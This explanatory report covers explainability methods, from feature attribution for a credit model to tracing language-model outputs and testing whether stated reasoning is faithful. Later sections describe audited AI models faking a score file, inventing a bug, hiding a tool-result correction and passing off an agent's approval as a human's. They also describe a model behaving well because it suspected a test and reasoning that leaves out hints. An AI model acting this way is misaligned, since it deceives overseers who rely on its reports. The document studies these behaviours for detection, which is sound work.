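Better sampling can fix only part of this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference. A method is linear if, when a model adds together a separate function of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

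Suppose a reviewer wants to use income's share to decide whether the model's risk rises or falls as income goes up from the applicant's level. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test and proved that, for any complete and linear method and a sufficiently flexible class of models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting "it rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

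Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone, and the applicant earns €36,000 while the reference earns €50,000. Completeness requires income's share to equal the difference between the two outputs, so every model that gives 23% at €36,000 and 10% at €50,000 has the same attribution. In one such model, risk might fall steadily between those incomes, while in another it might rise until €40,000 and then fall. A reviewer can't tell from the share which model the lender has.

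The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads, but experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues came closer to showing that. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction of change would help and which inputs mattered locally. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably.

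Linear models are an exception because the reviewer can recover an input's weight from its share and then predict the effect of any change to that input. In the loan case, dividing the debt ratio's share by its distance from the low-debt reference gives the weight (0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4). The record still has to include the reference. With the equal-debt reference, the division is 0 ÷ 0, so the reviewer can't recover the weight.

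### Inputs that move together

Income and debt ratio tend to be correlated, because income is part of the ratio. Training can then split the weight between them in many ways with almost the same accuracy, so a model that relies on income may rely on debt ratio after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in such conditions, no method can rank all the inputs both faithfully for each model and consistently across equally good models.

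*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured a related effect on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three drivers, and 8.0% had none in common. On US census data, sex could appear among the top three for one type of model but not for another, so an audit for sex discrimination would flag only one of them. The paper attributes these differences to real differences between the models. The explanation a reviewer sees for a single refusal may therefore be right about the model that made the decision, but it would be wrong to treat it as an explanation of a later version or of lending in general.

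Correlation also makes it harder to decide what "absent" means. One option is to fill in a missing input from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs that are present. Suppose a model uses income but not postcode, and postcode is a good guide to income. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected income, so postcode gets a share of the attribution. The other option is to fill in the missing input from all past applicants, whether or not they resemble this one. Postcode then gets no share, but this method runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real person has. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two options agree only when the inputs are independent. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know which option the lender used.

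### Explanations that survive a scrambled model

Gradient methods are most common for images, where every pixel is an input and the explanation is a saliency map that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn.

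Plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps as before. Their maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no trained model. Integrated Gradients maps kept the object's visible shape, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

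Later work complicated this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed the tests on these images. The paper concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other, though it accepted that an explanation must depend on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the idea of the test, applying it to an image classifier built to be interpretable. It treated the low rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the original maps were genuine. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent how the model used the image. Results for one network may also not carry over to another. According to *Explanation Stability Is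 a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), earlier studies of chest X-rays found that the repeatability of a saliency method varied with the network.

A lender can run the same check on its credit model by shuffling the repayment records across applicants, retraining the model and explaining its decision on the same applicant again. If the drivers hardly change, the attribution does not describe what the model learned. The check is needed even when the list of drivers looks plausible, because Krishna and colleagues cite research in which explanations made biased models look unbiased.

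### What can be repaired

The easiest solution is to choose the reference in advance and store it. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that solve physics equations, advises researchers to report the reference with every attribution. In its tests, two references gave about equally faithful explanations, though it warns that the resulting maps may look different. Likewise, in the loan case, both sets of shares were right, and the reader needed to know which question each set answered. For a refusal, a typical approved applicant is a sensible reference, because the person refused will probably ask why others got a loan.

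Exact calculation removes the random differences between runs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. But Tree SHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees, which many credit models are built from. For any type of model with ten inputs, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations of inputs. Exact calculation doesn't solve the problems of choosing a reference or handling correlated inputs.

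Some researchers have tried to make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models for agreement between explanations as well as accuracy. This seems more useful for avoiding confusion than for finding drivers, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for groups of cases in which different explanations already agree. It traces disagreement to two choices: how a method fills in absent inputs and how it treats inputs that act together. A lender could use this to show reviewers which applicants' explanations don't depend on those choices.

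An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Examples include the three-input loan model, short decision trees, rule lists and sums of simple curves. A reviewer can read the weights and work out the effect of any change. Krishna and colleagues observe that complex models are often more accurate, so choosing an interpretable one may lead to more wrong decisions, which the lender would have to measure on its own data. A weighted sum of 500 inputs is also hard for anyone to follow. Even a fully readable model gives different shares for different references, as the loan calculation shows, but the reviewer can ignore the shares and look at the formula.

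The best-supported alternative to attributions is to change an input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough repeated runs can answer questions that attributions cannot, provided the output doesn't change abruptly. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detected more than 90% of the models that were sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. That many runs would take a lot of compute for a large language model, but a credit model can finish them in seconds.

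Such tests can also show whether an attribution can be trusted. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings with the measured effects of interventions on internal features of a neural network. Most of the associations between the two were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Methods that were better at identifying important features were not always better at giving the direction of their effect. The study covered only one model, layer and task, and it tested patterns inside the network instead of named inputs such as income, so it provides little direct evidence about credit scoring. Its method would be easy to apply there, because changing an applicant's income is much simpler than changing one pattern inside a network.

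### The case for giving up on explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop using after-the-fact explanations of opaque models to build users' trust in complex systems. They accept interpretable models and the use of attributions to find bugs. Instead of explanations, they want domain experts to verify outputs against established knowledge and real results. They compare this with the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors prescribed safely for decades on the basis of clinical tests, without fully understanding how it works.

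Their central argument is that an explanation that captures everything a complex model does is too complicated for its users, while one that users can follow leaves out or distorts what the model does. This is persuasive against a short list of drivers offered as an explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an answer to a narrow question. For example, "With one missed payment fewer, the risk would have been 17.5%" is short, easy to follow and exactly true of the model, although it describes almost nothing else about it.

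Afroogh and colleagues also object that these methods explain the model and not the world. A model might use age only to correct other inputs for the effects of age, so that age looks important although it has no relationship with default. It would then be wrong to conclude that older people default more often. But a reviewer of a refusal is asking about the model. If it uses age in any way, the reviewer should know, and in this example the attribution would correctly show that it does. The objection carries more weight when a lender tells an applicant that they would fail to repay because of "low income".

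They are probably right that explanations are least reliable where people need them most. A simple approximation of a model tends to be less accurate near the decision boundary, and this applicant is only three points from the refusal line. They also cite discouraging studies on whether explanations improve human judgment at all.

Lenders can't check refusals against repayment outcomes, because no loan was made. A model with an excellent record can still refuse someone because of a wrong income figure, and its average accuracy won't help a reviewer find that error. Experts could verify the model as a whole, as Afroogh and colleagues propose, but someone investigating one refusal would still need to change the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

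### What an attribution entry should contain

The sample record in the earlier loan case named its attribution method and stated that it compared the applicant "with the average approved applicant". That isn't enough to check the result, because the average moves each time the lender approves another loan. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can determine an attribution, and recommend that researchers report them:

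- the value function, which defines what it means for an input to be absent
- the reference
- the path from the reference to the case, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
- the distribution of changed inputs, for methods such as LIME
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass shares backwards through a network's layers

Only some of these apply to any one method. For the three-input loan, an entry that a later reader could check might look like this:

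| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Model version; log-odds of default, −1.20, which converts to 23% |
| Input values | Debt ratio 0.45; missed payments 2; income €36,000 |
| Method | SHAP for linear models, software version, calculated exactly |
| Reference | Debt ratio 0.30; missed payments 0; income €30,000; score −2.20 |
| Absent inputs | Taken from the reference, ignoring correlations |
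| Shares, in log-odds | Debt ratio +0.60; missed payments +0.70; income −0.30 |
| Variation between runs | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Changes tested | One missed payment fewer: 17.5%, approve. Debt ratio 0.40: 19.8%, approve |

A reader can check that the shares and the reference score add up to −1.20. If they don't, someone has miscopied a figure or used another version of the model. The sum would also be correct with the equal-debt reference, so this check can't show whether the reference was sensible. The tested changes can show this, because they reveal that the debt ratio mattered even where its share is zero. The entry should also list changes that didn't reverse the decision, or the lender could keep only those that support its account.

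For a sampled method, the entry should also give the random seed, the number of samples and the range of each share over several runs. For LIME, it should add the kernel width σ and how well the simple model fitted. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating one run as a draw from a distribution, so a driver that reaches the top three in only two runs out of five should not appear on an employee's screen as a settled fact. Repeated runs can be slow. Hwang and colleagues once took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, which is practical for a contested refusal but perhaps not for every application.

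The lender would also have to keep the sample of past applicants used to fill in the absent inputs, since a different sample can produce different drivers. That sample contains other people's personal data, and once the lender deletes any of it, nobody can reproduce the shares exactly. The lender can avoid this problem by using a single invented reference person instead and recording that person's numbers in the log entry.

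## Tracing a language model's output to its sources and internal computation

Reviewers can trace the credit model's output by changing an input and running the model again, because every input is a named number that means the same thing for every applicant. The language model that summarised the bank letter takes tokens, and the 300th token might be "hospital" in one letter and "the" in the next. It therefore has no fixed list of inputs to attribute the output to, and no equivalent of a typical applicant to use as a reference. Deleting single words also leaves broken sentences, which are unlike most of the text the model learned from.

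Trying every combination of sentences is impractical too, since a letter with 40 sentences has about a trillion. A summary is also text rather than a single number, so somebody has to pick one statement in it and explain the probability of those exact words. Part of what produced the statement may not be in the letter, because the model also learned facts and phrases in training. Researchers therefore look for drivers in the prompt, the training data and the model's internal computation.

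### Citations the model writes itself

The lender could instruct the model to end each statement with a reference, such as "The applicant missed a payment in May [page 1, sentence 4]". This takes little effort, but the model generates the reference just as it generates the rest of the summary. The cited sentence may not support the statement, or it may support it without having affected the model. For example, a model can give an answer it learned in training and attach a passage that happens to agree. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to write it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document actually influenced the statement.

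How often citations support their claims depends heavily on the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports earlier results in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found much lower rates when it checked 4,649 citations from three open models answering unsolved biomedical research questions. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. All the cited sources existed, so checking only for existence would have caught none of these errors. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the result depends partly on the judge.

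*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, while surface measures of citation quality stayed stable. A one-page bank letter should be easier to cite correctly than hundreds of web pages, but the lender would have to check a sample of its own summaries to find out whether that holds.

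Whether the model used the passage it cited is harder to establish. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a test for this, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with added controls:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of those sentences and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
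3. They run the model again and check whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case, a small open model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

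On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 12.9%. On a set that used web pages, it moved for 25 of 864, or 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often, so this training had not made them more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan describe these as rates of unfaithful citation, which slightly overstates the result. The altered passage contains part of the claim, so the test measures how easily a few shared words can shift a citation away from its source. Ordinary documents may contain more or fewer passages with this kind of overlap. Even when the citation does not shift, the cited passage may not have influenced the answer.

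### Removing sentences from the letter

Removing a sentence from the letter is a more direct way to find out whether it mattered. The software can then compute how likely the model would have been to write the original statement from the shortened letter, so it doesn't need to write a new summary.

Suppose page 1 contains three sentences:

- A: "We did not receive the instalment due on 12 May."
- B: "We charged a late fee for the May instalment."
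- C: "The account has been open since 2019."

The table gives invented probabilities for the statement "The applicant missed a payment in May".

| Sentences left in the letter | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 0.41 |
| B and C | 40% | −0.41 |
| A and C | 55% | 0.20 |
| A and B | 60% | 0.41 |
| C only | 1% | −4.60 |

Removing only sentence A appears to have a modest effect on the statement, and removing only sentence B almost none, because each can substitute for the other. Removing both shows that the statement depended almost entirely on them.

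ContextCite avoids this mistake by removing random sets of sentences and fitting a weighted sum to the results:

log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w_A v_A + w_B v_B + w_C v_C

Each v is 1 if the sentence stays in and 0 if it is removed, b is a constant, and each weight w is that sentence's score. C makes no difference in any of the eight combinations, and fitting the formula to all of them gives scores of 2.8 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C. The fitted formula predicts a probability of 80% for the full letter instead of 60%, because a weighted sum can't represent that B adds little once A is there. LIME has the same weakness with named inputs.

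A real letter has too many combinations of sentences to try them all, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that most statements depend on only a few sentences. They therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and needs far fewer runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The same runs can score every statement in a summary.

The ContextCite paper tests the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite identified influential sentences better than the simpler methods in the comparison. One of those methods used attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much information passes from one token to another. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention weights are not a reliable substitute.

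The model may have misread a high-scoring sentence, so a high score doesn't mean that the statement is correct. Reviewers can use the scores to find the sentences behind a statement, and if those sentences don't support it, the statement is probably wrong. Llama-3-8B was substantially better at checking its own answers when Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave it only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the full text. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the text, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

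Removing sentences from page 1 can't explain the omission in the loan case, because none of them caused it. An investigator would still need the reruns with and without page 2.

The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to a text the lender supplies, and the provider of a rented model may withhold that probability. The lender could instead generate new summaries from each shortened letter and count how many contain the statement. With 32 versions of the letter and 20 summaries of each, the lender would need 640 summaries. Running ContextCite on an open model would be cheaper, but the scores would apply to that model and not to the one that wrote the summary.

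### Matching the output to training documents

If removing sentences from the input barely changes the probability of a statement, the model may have produced the statement from what it learned in training. For example, the summary might state that the bank offers payment holidays when the letter never mentions them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that also occur in an output.

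OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace starts a search at each word of the output and finds the longest exact match. It then adjusts the ends of each match so they don't split words, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

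A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the output. The phrase "missed a payment" probably occurs in thousands of training documents, and the model would almost certainly have learned it without any particular one of them. A long and distinctive match is much better evidence that the model memorised a passage. If the model learned a fact from a document that words it differently, there will be no match.

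*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this second problem on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up the match.

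Influence estimates aim at the cause itself:

influence of a document = p(statement | trained with it) − p(statement | trained without it)

Calculating exactly how each training document affected an answer would require retraining the model without that document, so researchers estimate the effect. *TRAK* (2023) tested one estimation method by training an existing language model further on a set of abstracts. It selected the facts that the model got right only after this training, then checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated them. The abstracts as a group probably taught the model those facts. But the test counts an abstract as correct if it states the fact, even if removing it would not change the answer, so the score partly reflects how well the method finds matching text.

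Both approaches require the training data, which a lender can't search unless the developer publishes it or offers a search service. They also help little with most of a summary, since a letter written after the model was trained can't be in that data.

### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model usually has many unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons means little to a reader. In *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper, Anthropic researchers work around this by building a replacement model out of parts that people can interpret more easily. The companion paper, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

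1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neuron layers with "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Their network has 30 million features.
2. For one prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add error nodes, which stand for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. Software calculates how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, and removes those that contribute little. The result is an attribution graph.
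4. A researcher labels the remaining features by reading texts in which they are active, then groups related ones by hand.
5. The researchers suppress or exchange these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph describes the replacement model, so without this test it would be only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

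Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. This estimate is their own impression of success rather than an accuracy rate, which would require knowing the right explanation in advance.

The labelling and grouping take skilled work for every prompt. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate part of this work, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on one small model, Gemma-2-2B. If an analyst could read a graph in an hour, reading one for each of the lender's 412 refusals in March would take more than ten working weeks, and at the success rate above only about 100 of the graphs would be satisfying. Each graph also explains the choice of only one output token, and a 300-word summary contains hundreds.

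Outsiders can use the method on some open models. Anthropic released the software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The software works only on models for which someone has already trained the replacement parts (*circuit-tracer* project page).

### The 2026 global workspace paper

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces a readable result with much less work. The title of their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes from a theory that the brain makes a small set of information available to many processes at once. The researchers report that Claude models have a similar set of internal representations, which they call the J-space. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

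A language model processes each token through a series of layers and stores its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change to h at each layer would affect the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J, for each layer. The readout, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is

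lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix that turns the output of the model's final layer into a score for each possible token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

These words can include steps that never appear in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation passed through the layers.

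To test whether the model used these steps, the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the rest of h unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 prompts that each required one unstated fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the intermediate fact took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model used the fact before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the exchange worked only because the "ant" pattern already contained some of "6". The researchers also split each intermediate fact's internal pattern into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, although that part accounted for only 10–15% of the pattern's variance.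 Exchanging the rest changed it in 28% of cases, and in only 6% once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The method was less reliable when one pattern was used for many purposes. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them, and 76 of 192 answers changed as predicted. The method did poorly on number words, which could be a problem for loan documents full of amounts and dates.

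In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in its readout both when it named the language and when it merely continued the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language it named, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. A reviewer therefore cannot conclude that a word affected the output just because it appears in the readout, since only an intervention can establish that.

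Much of the model's computation remains unexplained. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate. A list containing "bank", "missed" and "payment" wouldn't show whether the applicant or the bank had missed the payment. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some lists and haven't measured how common these are. They don't know what brings a concept into the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. The model can carry out well-practised behaviour without it.

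Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. However, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, in a commentary that Anthropic invited.

### Examples from a pre-release audit

Four of the paper's examples come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, an auditor asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word related to deception. In the third, the model corrected a tool result without saying so, and in the fourth, it passed off another AI agent's approval as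 a human's.

These examples show that the lens can give readable results on audit material, but not that it influenced the decision to release the model. The researchers selected the examples, and someone who read the transcripts could have found the edited score file without the lens. To judge whether the lens would work as an alarm, an auditor would need to know how often it reveals misconduct that readers miss, and how often "fake" appears during harmless work.

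Researchers came closer to an answer by testing models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common in the lens's readouts from these models and almost absent from those of a normal one. The lens also helped to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a staged test partly because it suspected the situation was a test. The scenario tempted the model to blackmail an executive, and it attempted this in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

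Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens at scale to flag transcripts for people to review, but they don't claim this would be enough to detect misaligned behaviour.

### Which methods suit daily review

The table compares the methods for a lender that reviews summaries every day.

| Method | Access needed | Time and cost per output | Known reliability | Possible with a rented closed model? |
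|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations written by the model | The output | Almost free to produce, but somebody must check them | 11–16% pointed to the wrong paper in *OpenBioRQ*; varies by task | Yes |
| ContextCite | Probabilities for a supplied text | 32 or more extra runs | Better than simpler methods on two small models | Only if the provider supplies the probabilities |
| OLMoTrace | An index of the training data | A fast search, after an expensive index | Misses reworded sources | Only if the provider offers the search |
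| Influence estimates | The training data and the model's internals | Heavy computation | Tested partly on finding matches | No |
| Attribution graphs | The model's internals and a replacement model | Skilled manual work | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts | No |
| J-lens | The model's internals | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus interpretation | 54–70% of exchanges worked as predicted, which is not an error rate for the readout | No |

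For a two-page letter, the best check is for an employee to read it. This takes a few minutes and can reveal both unsupported statements and omissions. Tracing methods become more useful when the source is a file of several hundred pages. The lender could then require citations with short quotations and have an ordinary program check that each quotation occurs in the cited passage. The program would catch invented quotations, but a person would still have to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

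Removal tests are practical for contested cases if the lender runs an open model or its provider supplies the probabilities. The tests require the prompt and model version from the decision record.

Attribution graphs and the J-lens suit the model's developer better, since it has the necessary access and can spend days investigating one worrying behaviour. A lender that runs an open model could compute J-lens readouts with little computation using Anthropic's published code, but an employee with a queue of cases would have little use for a list of words that may not have affected the summary.

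## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows why it answered

An employee can read a model's stated reasoning far more easily than a list of words from its internal layers. Suppose the lender also asks its language model whether the bank letter gives grounds for an exception to the refusal. Before answering "no", the model writes: "The letter confirms a missed payment and gives no reason for it. The policy allows exceptions only for documented hardship." Those may be its actual reasons. But the model might have given the same answer without writing these sentences, or it might have been influenced by something they leave out, such as a note in the prompt that the credit officer favours refusal.

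### How a model produces its reasoning

Each token of a model's reasoning becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer that follows. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to use this. The model attempts many problems, and software rewards the attempts that end well.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, many of them from the large AI companies, argues that models have to write out some of their reasoning on difficult tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which results move only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers, the model must write down an intermediate result, as a person does during a long multiplication, and that result then re-enters at the first layer.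 Models learn mostly from human writing, so people can usually understand this text, though nothing guarantees it.

On an easy task, a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything and then produce a justification. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this post-hoc rationalisation and describe two other ways stated reasoning can mislead. A model may need the extra computation it gets from writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. It may also encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would not notice (steganography).

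### Full text and summaries

The lender may never receive the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only a summary. Google shows the full text in its developer console, but a program that calls the model gets only a signed code. Anthropic offers three display modes, one of which returns the full text.

Providers have reasons to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues add that if users could see the reasoning, developers might come under pressure to train it to look harmless, which would make it less informative. They don't recommend either showing or withholding it.

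A summary can also lose information. If the full reasoning contains "the officer expects a refusal" and the summary leaves it out, the employee can't discover the omission. But the full text can be hard to follow. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

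Even professional auditors get limited access to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a three-day test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, which could see Astra's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

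### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives the model a reason to change its answer and then looks for that reason in the text:

1. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The tester asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor prefers C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the tester counts the hint as a driver.
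4. For those cases only, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions relying on the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that changed their answers. Suggested answers and patterns in the order of the options changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of completeness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their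 reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Hints in the text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. A separate procedure searched the reasoning for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

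| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
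| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree most about the expert's opinion. A keyword search counts any passage that names the professor, including one that dismisses the opinion and then reaches the same answer on other grounds. The rates also vary between studies of the same model. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A lender therefore cannot assume that a model's published faithfulness rate applies to the lender's own prompts.

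The differences between hints are more useful to the lender, because models were least likely to acknowledge a claim about their own earlier answer, and a prompt that includes the result of a previous review creates a similar situation. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Model size made little difference in Young's test, although average acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

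Reviewers who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found a mention of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress mention of the hint. That seems too strong, because the prompt told them to select one option and a short reply has little room for reasons.

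The test can detect only influences that the tester planted, and it misses a hint that made the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway. Young ran each question once without a hint, and language models can change their answers for other reasons, so some of the 10,276 changes may have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been correct. The questions came from exams, and none of the models had to act on a real document.

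Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in answers to ordinary questions, for instance by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered "yes". A model might answer "yes" to both "Was the May instalment larger than June's?" and "Was the June instalment larger than May's?", with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the change of argument to support the same answer suggests that the answer came first. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

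### Editing or cutting the reasoning

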